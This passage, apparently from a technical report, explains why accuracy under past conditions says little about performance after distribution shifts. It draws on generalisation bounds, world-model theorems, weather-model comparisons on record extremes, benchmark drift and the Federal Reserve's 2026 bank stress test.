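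$\lambda$ is the smallest combined error that any single rule in $H$ achieves on both distributions:

$$\lambda=\min_{h\in H}\big[R_P(h)+R_Q(h)\big].$$

The joint error term is small if one rule works well in both the old and the new conditions. Estimating it requires labels from the new conditions, because it includes $R_Q(h)$, the rule's error rate in those conditions.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the rule that achieves $\lambda$. Whenever $f$ is wrong on a new case, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two rules disagree. They disagree on new cases at most $D_H(P,Q)$ more often than on historical ones. On historical cases, they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and $D_H(P,Q)$ gives the bound.

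For the factory machine, $\lambda$ is the only uncertain term. The coin keeps the light on half the time, so the distribution of inputs does not change and $D_H(P,Q)=0$. The rule that copies the light has a historical error of 20% on either machine. On the wired machine, its error is still 20% after the coin tosses begin, so $\lambda$ is 40% and the bound is 60%. On the overheating machine, its error rises to 50%, so $\lambda$ is 70% and the bound is 90%. The engineer can estimate the historical error and $D_H(P,Q)$ in advance, but they are the same for both machines. Both bounds are far above the true errors of 20% and 50%.

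The problem remains whichever class of rules is chosen. A very flexible class may contain two rules that agree on every historical input and disagree on every new one. $D_H(P,Q)$ is then 100%, and the bound guarantees nothing. A narrow class keeps $D_H(P,Q)$ smaller but makes it less likely that any of its rules works in both conditions. A developer who reports a small distance between old and new inputs as evidence of safety is therefore also assuming that $\lambda$ is small, and should justify that assumption.

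### What competence across many shifts proves

Success under many different shifts supports a much stronger conclusion than accuracy in one setting. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it has low regret across a large enough set of shifts. Regret is how much worse the agent does on average than the best possible policy.

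For example, suppose an AI system has to predict whether the factory machine will stop, without seeing the light. The engineers tell it that they will force the light on with probability $p$, and otherwise prevent the machine from stopping. The chance of a stop is then $0.8p$ for the wired machine and $0.5p$ for the overheating machine. A system that always makes the best prediction will switch from "no stop" to "stop" once that chance passes 50%. This happens at $p=62.5\%$ for the wired machine and never happens for the overheating machine. An observer who sees the system switch at 62.5% can calculate the causal effect of the light, $0.5/0.625=0.8$, without looking inside the system.

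If the system isn't perfect, the observer recovers the effect less precisely. A system that loses at most 5 percentage points of accuracy might switch between about 59% and 66%, which would put the effect between 76% and 84%.

Richens and Everitt extend this method to whole networks of causes, including variables that the agent never observes. The shifts they consider are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes one variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing it, adding a constant to it or reversing it. In almost all environments, an observer who knows an optimal agent's decisions under all such shifts can reconstruct every causal relation among the variables that affect the agent's success. If the agent's regret is low but not zero, the error in the reconstruction grows in proportion to the regret, and the observer may miss weak causal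 links. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to perform well under these shifts.

For example, a doctor might move to a ward where every patient has received an unfamiliar treatment. To assess these patients well without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI system would need the same knowledge to do this.

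This is why competence across shifts is better evidence than accuracy in one setting. On the original log, the same prediction is best for both factory machines, so a correct prediction doesn't show which machine the system has learned about. After the intervention, the best predictions for the two machines differ, and a system that reliably makes the right ones must have information that distinguishes them.

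Richens and Everitt point out that the result also implies that no learning method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts if the training data are not enough to determine which variable causes which.

The theorem derives causal knowledge from competence, so to use it an evaluator must first establish that the system has low regret under local interventions on every relevant variable. No practical test programme covers that much, and success under twenty tested shifts does not meet the condition. Richens and Everitt expect that a smaller set of shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much.

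They also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment in ways that matter for its success. This fits a system that only predicts, but not one whose lending decisions change how borrowers behave. They expect the proof can be extended to such cases. The shifts they consider don't include new variables or changes in which cases reach the system, such as the change in subprime borrowers after lenders began selling most of their loans.

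### What competence at many goals proves

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) removes the restriction that decisions cannot affect the environment. The agent moves through a finite set of states by taking actions and can see which state it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action taken in one state leads to a given next state never changes. A world model here is a set of estimates of those probabilities.

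The agent receives goals made of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one state and then another. Its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The theorem states that an observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate every transition probability $p$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method again finds the point at which the agent's choice switches. Suppose an action works 70% of the time. The observer offers the agent two alternative goals for 100 attempts at the action, succeeding at most $k$ times or succeeding more than $k$ times. The agent's first move shows which goal it is pursuing. An optimal agent will start to prefer "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches 70, from which the observer can infer the 70% success rate.

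For such an action, the choices of an agent with $\delta=0.1$ on goals of up to 101 steps reveal the probability to within about 7 percentage points. Goals of up to 401 steps halve that error. An agent that only tries to get the next step right need not have a world model, and Richens and colleagues prove that its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Success on long tasks is therefore much better evidence of a world model than success on single steps.

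This theorem covers new goals in an unchanged environment, so it is less useful for a large shift than its title may suggest. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge. If two variables change together at each step, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know this if someone intervenes on one of them. For example, an AI system might run a factory well for years without learning whether the warning light stops the machine.

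*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot fully observe their environment. For agents that act at random, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one-half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternative goals always has at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices carry no information about the environment. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough for agents that don't act at random.

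Cifuentes explains that the extension to hidden states depends on goals that refer to the true state of the world, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The proof also does not penalise delay, so after the first move, wandering at random is an optimal way to pursue these goals. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

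All these theorems prove that an agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained systems have accurate world models in practice.

### Predicting a system's choice in a new environment

An evaluator usually has the opposite problem. They have many observations of a system in one environment and need to predict its choices in another. Bellot and colleagues work out how much past behaviour implies in the earlier example, where the medical system must choose between treatments A and B while a second drug holds patients' blood pressure at one level. Their reasoning is the same as for the 40% to 90% range on the factory machine.

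In the training population, 40% of patients already had that level of blood pressure, so holding it there changes nothing for them. Among these patients, B always succeeded and A succeeded half the time. For the other 60%, the observations contain no evidence of how either treatment would work at the new level, so the system could believe any success rate from 0% to 100%. Across the whole population, its believed success rate therefore lies between 40% and 100% for B, and between 20% and 80% for A. B's believed advantage could be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points, so the evaluator can't rule out either choice.

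To rule out A, the evaluator needs the lowest possible rate for B to exceed the highest possible rate for A. Let $s$ be the share of training cases in which the new condition already held, and let $b$ and $a$ be the success rates of B and A in those cases. If the choice of treatment doesn't affect $s$, and the evaluator knows nothing else about the patient, the requirement is

$$sb>sa+(1-s),\qquad\text{or}\qquad s>\frac{1}{1+b-a}.$$

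With $b=1$ and $a=0.5$, more than two-thirds of the training patients would need to have had that blood pressure. Even if B always succeeded and A always failed, more than half would need to have had it. Past behaviour in a single environment can therefore rule out a choice only if the new condition was already common there. Large shifts often involve conditions that were rare or absent, and this method gives no useful prediction for them.

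Bellot and colleagues derive similar guarantees under other assumptions. In the table below, a treatment's guaranteed advantage is the smallest advantage, in percentage points, that the system's own estimate could give it and still fit the observations. An evaluator could rule out the other treatment only if this number were positive.

| What the evaluator knows or assumes | Guaranteed advantage of B over A | Guaranteed advantage of A over B |
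|---|---|---|
| The drug fixes blood pressure, and the system's beliefs about training are exact | −40 | −80 |
| As above, but the system's beliefs are only approximately right | −55 | −88 |
| The drug fixes blood pressure, but the system pursues a proxy that agrees with at least 90% of good outcomes | −64 | −82 |
| An unknown cause has raised the share of patients at that level to 90% | −55 | −100 |
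| Something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what | −100 | −100 |

The last row follows from a general theorem. An evaluator who knows which variables a shift affects, but nothing about how they change, cannot rule out any decision from past behaviour, however much of it they have observed. Information about the new environment helps, and so does seeing the system perform well in several environments, including experimental ones that change only some of the relevant variables.

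These results depend on assumptions that favour the evaluator. The main theorem assumes that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training, always chooses what it expects to work best, and pursues the outcome that the evaluator measures. The evaluator must also have seen the results of every available decision. If the system's real goal has no known relation to the measured outcome, the bounds become uninformative. The framework also assumes that the system's internal model changes only through what the system is told about the shift, so it doesn't cover a system that keeps learning after deployment.

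These are limits on what an evaluator can infer from behaviour alone. Knowledge of the causal structure can tighten the bounds. In one variant of the medical example, Bellot and colleagues assume that a recorded variable accounts for any other link between blood pressure and the outcome, which narrows the range. Tests on a model's internals may provide evidence beyond its past choices. The evaluator can also run the system in the new condition, for example by giving the medical system simulated patients who take the second drug. This would show which treatment the system chooses for those patients, but not whether the treatment would work.

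## How accurate AI systems performed when conditions changed

The theorems show what an evaluator cannot infer from past accuracy, but not how often accurate systems fail in practice. Researchers have studied this by changing a system's conditions, or waiting for them to change, and comparing its results before and after. The findings are mixed, partly because studies scored the same kind of system in different ways.

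### Routes, orbits and board games

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and co-authors trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. The models nearly always suggested legal turns, but they became much worse at completing routes when the researchers forced detours. A detour takes the car off the usual sequence of turns, so recovering from it requires an accurate street map. The maps that the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets that do not exist.

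In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems under Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would be next. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

The researchers then trained the model further to predict a new quantity, the gravitational force on each planet. They used orbits from our own solar system and gave the model the correct force for 1% of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They next trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to find the law of gravity its predictions implied. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses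 and $r$ is the distance between them. The search returned a different incorrect formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

This experiment changed the question the network had to answer but kept the conditions the same, since the planets obeyed the same laws throughout. It is evidence that accurate orbit predictions don't require knowledge of gravity. It is weaker evidence that the network had no usable information about forces, because a different method of further training might have extracted some.

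Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network to predict the next move in the board game Othello from a list of earlier moves, and about 90% of each network's top predictions were legal. When the researchers trained the networks further to reproduce the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Predicting a legal move requires only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal, so the networks may not have learned the rest. Questions such as which player has more pieces do require the rest, and networks did better on them if they treated identical boards alike and different boards differently.

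*From Kepler to Newton*, a reply presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, attributes the failure on planets to how Vafa and colleagues set up the training. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together in space. In the reply, the model instead predicts coordinates as ordinary numbers, learns to correct small errors in the positions it receives, and has to rely on recent positions. With only the first two changes, the model learned to fit an ellipse to each orbit, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. With all three, it learned to compute gravitational forces.

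Both strategies predict ordinary orbits well, but they would give different answers after a large shift. Suppose a planet moves in a circle and the sun suddenly loses half its mass. A forecaster who fits an ellipse to the planet's past positions will predict that it continues in the same circle, but under Newton's laws the planet will leave the solar system. A planet in a circular orbit of radius $r$ around a mass $M$ moves at speed $\sqrt{GM/r}$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant. Once the mass has halved, the escape speed is $\sqrt{2G(M/2)/r}$, which equals the planet's speed.

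The reply shows that a transformer can learn the right law from this kind of data, so the original result doesn't reflect a general limit of transformers. But predictive accuracy would not have led a developer to the better set-up. Vafa and colleagues had also tried ordinary numbers instead of bins, and kept the bins because they worked better. The reply's changes build in fairly general assumptions, but its researchers knew that gravity acts from moment to moment and could check whether the model had found the right law. Someone who models loan defaults has no equivalent of Newton's law to check against.

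### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting tests AI models under real changes in conditions. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, while physics-based models calculate future weather from physical equations. Case studies of individual events gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues noted in a May 2026 conference talk that AI models had predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than a leading physics-based model, but had larger errors on their intensity. The AI models also forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well, but did worse than the physics-based model on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

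In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) made a systematic comparison instead of using case studies. They compared AI models with HRES, the physics-based high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it went beyond anything in the data for that place and month between 1979 and 2017. HRES consistently outperformed the AI models on records, which the AI models underestimated in both frequency and severity. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, concluded in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

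Two papers from October 2026, one co-written by Zhang, dispute what this comparison shows. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three AI models on 2022 weather, using the earlier study's definition of a record. When they scored only occasions when a record occurred, as that study had, HRES generally did better. They then also counted false alarms. The table gives their results for heat records, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

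| Model | Share of actual records missed | Share of forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES correctly forecast about 53 and Aurora about 27. But HRES also forecast about 99 records that did not occur, compared with 11 for Aurora.

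This difference follows partly from how developers train the AI models. Suppose a city's record high is 40°C, and the evidence supports a 70% chance of 36°C tomorrow and a 30% chance of 41°C. The forecast that minimises expected squared error is the average, 37.5°C, which is below the record. A model trained to minimise squared error will therefore miss every record of this kind, even if it has learned the probabilities exactly. HRES simulates one possible future, which can include a record, instead of averaging over many.

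Scoring forecasts only on record days favours exaggerated forecasts, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. In the same example, someone who always forecasts 41°C makes no error on record days, while the 37.5°C forecast is 3.5 degrees too low. Over all days, though, always forecasting 41°C gives a mean squared error of 17.5, against 5.25 for the 37.5°C forecast.

When Biegert and colleagues used a score that penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer range. But a city that would rather open cooling centres unnecessarily than leave people without them might reasonably prefer HRES.

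Biegert and colleagues also recalibrated each model by converting its forecasts into probabilities based on how they had compared with actual outcomes. After this, the physics-based model HRES no longer had a consistent advantage. A related analysis found roughly the same information about extremes in all four models, although Pangu-Weather consistently had the least. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a similar method on temperature, wind, pressure and rainfall, and found that AI models gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, including at record thresholds. However, Biegert and colleagues fitted the recalibration to the same outcomes that they scored, so it measures what a forecaster could potentially learn from a model using outcomes that are not available before the first event of its kind.

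Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, avoided the problem by testing AI models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. They compared two of these, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 simulations on forecasts of record temperatures over land in 2022. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if the record occurred, 0 if not). Three days ahead, WeatherNext2's score for heat records was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better.

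Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures, depending on the forecast's lead time, were hotter than all 50 physics-based simulations, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext2. For example, when London passed its 1979–2017 record on 19 July 2022, the physics-based forecasts were all too cool, even those issued 12 hours earlier. The AI models, particularly WeatherGen, gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

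Some of the physics-based ensemble's error was a stable bias that past data could correct. Wessel and colleagues fitted a simple statistical adjustment to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019. This reduced the share of records the ensemble missed entirely to between 9% and 16%, but the adjusted forecasts predicted too many records and still had worse Brier scores than either AI model.

The ranking also depended on which data Wessel and colleagues treated as the truth. They had checked the forecasts against the starting conditions of ECMWF's operational forecasts, which contained 795,818 record-breaking cases in 2022. ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, contained 622,799, and only 317,268 cases appeared in both. When scored against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records than the AI models in some comparisons. The researchers then checked the forecasts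 against readings from 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI model had trained on directly. WeatherNext2 again beat the physics-based ensemble on records, by 10% for forecasts 72 hours ahead and by 19% at 84 hours.

This is good evidence that some AI models can forecast record heat, but it covers only one year and one variable. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI models can forecast tropical cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record. Physics World reports that the team that made the original comparison is now testing probabilistic AI models too.

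A local record may also be a smaller shift than it appears. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* discusses "gray swans", weather events that are physically possible but so rare that the historical record contains none. An event that has never been recorded in one region can be common in another. For example, training data from the whole planet includes many temperatures of 40°C, even if none are from London. Some of the models were also trained on years after 2017, so their training data could include temperatures above the thresholds that the researchers used to define records.

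### Rankings and error levels

Knowing which of two models is more accurate is different from knowing how often each is wrong. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many models, mostly image classifiers, on their original test data and on data from changed conditions, such as new photographs of the same kinds of object. Models that were more accurate on the original data were usually more accurate on the new data too. For many of the changes, plotting the two accuracies against each other after some rescaling gave points close to a straight line.

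With $A_P$ for a model's accuracy in the historical conditions and $A_Q$ for its accuracy in the new ones, both suitably rescaled, such a line has the form

$$A_Q\approx a+b\,A_P.$$

If $b$ is positive, the most accurate model on the old data will also be the most accurate on the new data, whatever the value of $a$. But its accuracy on the new data depends on both $a$ and $b$. To estimate them, an evaluator needs results for at least two models on the new data.

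If AI systems keep the same accuracy ranking when conditions change, the ranking helps someone choose between them, but it does not validate any of them. Suppose a lender has three models for predicting loan defaults, which are wrong about 4%, 5% and 6% of past loans, and about 14%, 15% and 16% of loans in a recession. The lender was right to choose the first model, but if it also planned its reserves around a 4% error rate, the plan will fail.

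The weather-station results show the same gap in real data. WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen beat the physics-based ensemble both on ECMWF's data and at the stations. But the share of records that were hotter than every forecast from either AI model was at most 21% on ECMWF's data and about 50% at the stations.

The ranking of models by accuracy can change too. Miller and his co-authors found that, for some shifts, accuracy beforehand was only weakly related to accuracy afterwards. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), by Damien Teney and co-authors, later reported cases in which models that were more accurate in-distribution (ID) tended to be less accurate out-of-distribution (OOD).

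Misleading cues can make the system that was most accurate on past data the least accurate in deployment. For example, three hypothetical skin cancer classifiers might score 90%, 92% and 94% on past images, with the higher scores coming from greater reliance on doctors' ink marks. On images without the ink, the same classifiers might score 85%, 80% and 75%, respectively.

Even if accuracy on ordinary images predicts accuracy on altered ones across a wide range of models, it can be of little help in choosing between similar models. If one classifier scores 95% on ordinary photographs and another scores 60%, the first will probably also do better on blurred photographs. But when D'Amour and colleagues retrained copies of one classifier, small differences in accuracy on ordinary images were a poor guide to performance on altered ones. Buyers usually choose between systems with similar scores,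 so their situation is closer to the second case.

### Language-model scores that go out of date

Thomas and colleagues measured how gradual change affects language models' error levels and rankings. They first pretrained small models on web text from a single year and tested each one on text from other years. Performance fell as the gap between the years grew. It fell more when the test text was newer than the training text, which is always the case in deployment.

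In back-tests of 19 models on 12 datasets, using the latest year's score instead of the average of all earlier years cut the mean error from about 3.1 percentage points to 2.0. Errors of that size would be tolerable for many purposes.

Thomas and colleagues analysed published results for 28 models from May 2023 to April 2025 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that keeps adding new problems. After they grouped related models, a score from one month predicted the next month's score with an average error of 8.2 points, while a score from twelve months before had an average error of 18.7 points. Some older problems may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the older scores. But when the researchers used only problems from after each model's training cutoff, the latest month's score was still a much better guide than the long-run average.

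A buyer who relies on old scores can also choose the wrong model. In one dataset, models sort scientific papers by subject from their titles. A buyer who relied on each model's average past score would have picked Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 years tested, but Qwen3-32B, in its reasoning mode, was the best model in 10 of them. Llama's lead in the early years kept its average higher long after Qwen had overtaken it.

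Thomas and colleagues separated errors in the forecast level from errors in the ranking. Let $e_m$ be the error in the forecast score of model $m$ for a given dataset and period, and let $\bar e$ be the average error over all the models. Then

$$e_m=\bar e+(e_m-\bar e).$$

If new questions are harder for all the models, their forecasts will be too high by a similar amount. This shared error, $\bar e$, does not affect the models' ranking. Only the rest of each model's forecast error can make a buyer choose the wrong model.

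In the monthly data, using the latest month's score instead of the long-run average reduced the total forecast error by 19.8%, but by only 3.3% after the researchers removed the shared part of the error. The latest month's score was also worse than the long-run average at picking the best model. Chronos-2, a statistical forecasting model that uses the whole series of past scores, reduced the total error by 38.2% and the remaining part by 23.3%, and improved the choice of model. An evaluator who wants both a good ranking and a reliable error estimate therefore has to test for each.

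These results support relying on recent scores while conditions change slowly. They are not evidence about a sudden change, because a forecast based on last month's score assumes that next month will be similar.

### Agent rankings on new tasks

Agents, which are language models that plan and use software tools, can fail in more ways than a model that answers single questions. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on whether rankings of agents hold on new tasks. Some of it comes from a competition in which 149 teams entered agents to work on the operation and maintenance of industrial equipment. The organisers scored entries on a public set of tasks and then on a hidden one.

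For planning, the ranking of the 20 teams partly carried over from the public to the hidden results, with a rank correlation of 0.69. (A rank correlation of 1 means the order was the same, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.) But the average hidden score was 11.3 points below the average public score, so teams usually did worse than their public scores suggested. The public scores also separated the teams poorly, with only eight different values among the 20.

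For carrying out tasks, the rank correlation was −0.13. With only 13 teams, the 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to +0.45, so the result is compatible with anything from a moderately preserved ranking to a largely reversed one. Patel and colleagues also cite a comparison of agents on six benchmarks, where the rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Success on one benchmark can therefore be a good or poor guide to success on another, and a buyer can't tell from the range alone which to expect for a new use.

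PHMForge is a benchmark of 99 tasks in which agents predict equipment failures. The best agent completed 80.8% of the tasks. The table shows how success rates changed when the researchers varied one aspect of the test.

| Change | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks on bearings to tasks on motors | 84.1% | 42.7% |
| From precise requests to vague ones in an operator's style | 80.6% | 48.6% |
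| From having specialised tools to having none | 80.8% | 25% |

The drop from bearings to motors is hard to interpret because the motor tasks may have been more difficult. The drop on vague requests is better evidence of a failure to transfer, since the wording changed but the equipment and task format stayed the same. Some of that drop may still reflect real ambiguity about what the operator wanted.

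Patel and colleagues propose ranking agents by how well their results carry over, instead of by average score alone. They suggest three tests of increasing difficulty, which set aside a random part of the tasks, leave out a whole type of equipment, or reword requests and add irrelevant details while keeping the task the same. They argue that passing the first test means little, but failing it is a serious warning. They have not yet tested whether their ranking predicts results better than the average score does, and all of their tests use one benchmark. They also have no data linking any of these rankings to outcomes in real factories.

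### What separated success from failure

AI weather models probably handled record heat partly because a heatwave changes their inputs but not the physical laws by which heat moves through air and soil, and because forecasts do not affect the weather. McFadden's railway forecast similarly succeeded because commuters' priorities stayed much the same. The subprime mortgage models failed after lenders changed their behaviour.

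The variety of the training data probably helped as well. A global weather model is trained on several decades of data from deserts, coasts and mountains, so an extreme that is new to one place may combine patterns that appeared separately in the training data. A lender's model trained on data from one country and one economic cycle has far fewer patterns to draw on.

Accurate systems can still fail when the underlying process is stable. Gravity did not change when Vafa and colleagues tested their model on forces instead of positions. The model failed because it could predict positions almost perfectly without representing the force law, so its training did little to make it learn one. Similarly, confusing two boards that allowed the same moves did not worsen the Othello networks' training performance. An evaluator can check for this problem before deployment by identifying the distinctions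 the new use requires and asking whether a system that ignored them would have scored worse on the old data.

Models that forecast a single average temperature missed most heat records, while models that forecast a range of possible temperatures did much better. If a decision depends on rare events, the evaluator should therefore score the probabilities the system assigns to those events, and count both misses and false alarms.

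These explanations come from comparing a few very different studies, so other differences between the studies could also account for the results. Retraining offers a more direct test. Wessel and colleagues suggest retraining a weather model without extreme events to find out how much its forecasts depend on having seen similar ones. A lender could likewise train its model without data from the 2008 recession, then test it on that period. Accurate predictions would be evidence that the model can extrapolate to a recession of that kind, but much weaker evidence that it can extrapolate to one in which the government covers missed payments.

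## How a bank stress test is built and run

A bank stress test estimates what would happen to a bank under severe, specified conditions, whether or not those conditions are likely. Supervisors run these tests because they need to know whether banks would survive a severe recession before one happens. Testing a model on the 2008 recession helps, but the next severe recession may have a different cause.

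The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, runs a stress test every year. Its 2026 test covered 32 large banks. The Fed chose a severe scenario, specified how each economic variable in it would change over time, and estimated each bank's losses and revenue under those conditions. It then calculated how much capital each bank would have left. Capital is, roughly, shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

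### A scenario that is not a forecast

The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) describes a baseline scenario, which follows the average view of private forecasters, and a "severely adverse" scenario. The severely adverse scenario begins when investors suddenly lose their appetite for risk. Share prices fall by 58% in three quarters, and firms cut jobs and investment. Unemployment rises from 4.5% to a peak of 10% in the third quarter of 2027. House prices fall by 30% and commercial property prices by 39%.

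The Fed says several times that the scenario is not a forecast, so it is better judged by whether it is harsh enough, and in the right places, to expose a weak bank than by whether it comes true. The Fed deliberately makes the scenario harsher after good years, when banks and investors may have taken on more risk. For example, share prices rose by 16% over 2025, so they fall further in this scenario than in the 2025 one. House prices fall a little less than the 33% in the 2025 scenario, because they had fallen relative to incomes.

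### Fixing the paths

The scenario has 28 variables, 16 describing the US economy and 12 describing other countries. The Fed sets the most important ones using written guides, which give either a formula or a range to choose from. In 2026 it set most of the values it could choose near the upper third of their ranges.

| Variable | What the guide allows | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Rises to at least 10%, peaking after 6 to 8 quarters | 10%, in the seventh quarter |
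| Commercial property prices | Fall by 30% to 45%, with the low after 8 to 10 quarters | 39%, in the eighth quarter |
| Gap between mortgage rates and 10-year government bond yields | Widens by 0.7 to 1.6 points, peaking after 3 to 4 quarters | 1.3 points, in the third quarter |

A small model of the economy then calculates other variables from the unemployment path. It uses Okun's law, a historical relation between unemployment and output, to produce a 4.6% fall in GDP. A Phillips curve lowers inflation from 2.8% to 1%. A Taylor rule, which sets interest rates according to inflation and spare capacity, lowers the three-month Treasury rate from 3.7% to 0.1%.

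The scenario therefore depends on a model before anyone has estimated loan losses. The model's Phillips curve is the kind of relation that Lucas warned could change when policy does. The choice of model may matter a good deal. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose by 5.9 points and GDP fell by 7.8%, or about 1.3% of GDP for each point of unemployment. In 2026 the ratio is about 0.8. The Fed attributes the smaller fall in GDP to both the new model and different starting conditions. The 2026 recession would look much milder than the 2025 one in a loss model that uses GDP as its input, but nearly the same in one that uses unemployment.

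The Fed also checks its choices against the past. The falls in long-term interest rates are close to those of 2007–2009, and the foreign recessions match how far other economies fell below forecasts in that period. But the historical data published with the scenario starts in 2000, and 2007–2009 is the only comparable episode in it, since the Fed describes the recessions of the early 2000s and 2020 as much shallower or shorter than the one in the scenario.

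### Translating unemployment into loan losses

In its background to the results, the Federal Reserve (2026) explains that its own models combine the scenario with data that each bank reports about its finances and risks. These are translation models, which banks call satellite models, and the loan-loss part of the test is a translated-input probe. A common form of the calculation for a group of loans is

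$$\text{loss}=PD(s)\times LGD(s)\times EAD(s),$$

where $s$ is the scenario, $PD$ is the probability that a borrower defaults, $LGD$ (loss given default) is the share of the debt that the bank fails to recover, and $EAD$ (exposure at default) is the amount the borrower owes at that point. The last term can exceed today's balance, because people and firms in trouble often draw on credit lines before they default.

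The estimated loss depends heavily on the first term, the default rate. If the lender with $10 billion of loans recovers half of each bad debt, the default rates that its linear, curved and tree models predicted at 10% unemployment imply losses of $250 million, $370 million and about $150 million respectively. Errors in the three terms also multiply. A bank that underestimates each term by 10% underestimates its loss by about 27%, since 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.73.

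The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* reports projected loan losses of $625 billion over nine quarters.

| Type of loan | Projected loss, $ billion | Share of loan balances |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 203.0 | 17.1% |
| Business loans | 158.2 | 9.0% |
| Commercial property | 76.5 | 8.8% |
| Other consumer loans, such as car and student loans | 54.1 | 7.3% |
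| First mortgages | 22.5 | 1.5% |
| Second mortgages and home equity credit lines | 5.5 | 3.2% |
| Other loans | 105.0 | 3.8% |

The low figure for first mortgages is plausible despite a 30% fall in house prices, because prices at the end of 2025 were about 37% higher than five years earlier. The fall would take them back to roughly 96% of their level at the end of 2020. Many people who bought before then would still owe less than the house is worth, and could sell it and repay the bank if they lost their jobs. Credit card debt has no such collateral. The accuracy of the 1.5% figure still depends on borrowers behaving as they did in the data, which subprime borrowers did not.

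The translation also varies greatly by bank. Projected losses on business loans range from 3.4% of balances at Deutsche Bank's US arm to 48.5% at Morgan Stanley. But ten banks have the same projected loss rate on credit cards, 17.4%. This suggests the Fed gave at least some of them a common figure instead of estimating one from their own borrowers.

### What machine learning adds to the translation

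Many translation models are regressions, in which an analyst decides beforehand how default rates may depend on unemployment, house prices and so on. A random forest, an alternative from machine learning, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. It can find patterns that a regression includes only if the analyst adds them. For example, a rise in unemployment may cause few defaults while house prices are rising but many once they have fallen, because people who lose their jobs can no longer sell their homes for enough to repay the debt.

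But a forest does not solve the problem of missing conditions. For a scenario $x$, a standard forest predicts a weighted average of default rates $d_i$ from the past:

$$\hat d(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,d_i,\qquad w_i(x)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i w_i(x)=1.$$

An ordinary random forest averages its trees' predictions, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. The forest therefore has the same limit as the lender's single tree: it can never predict a default rate higher than the worst in the training data. It is a risky choice for a severe scenario, even if it predicts more accurately than the regression in every held-out month.

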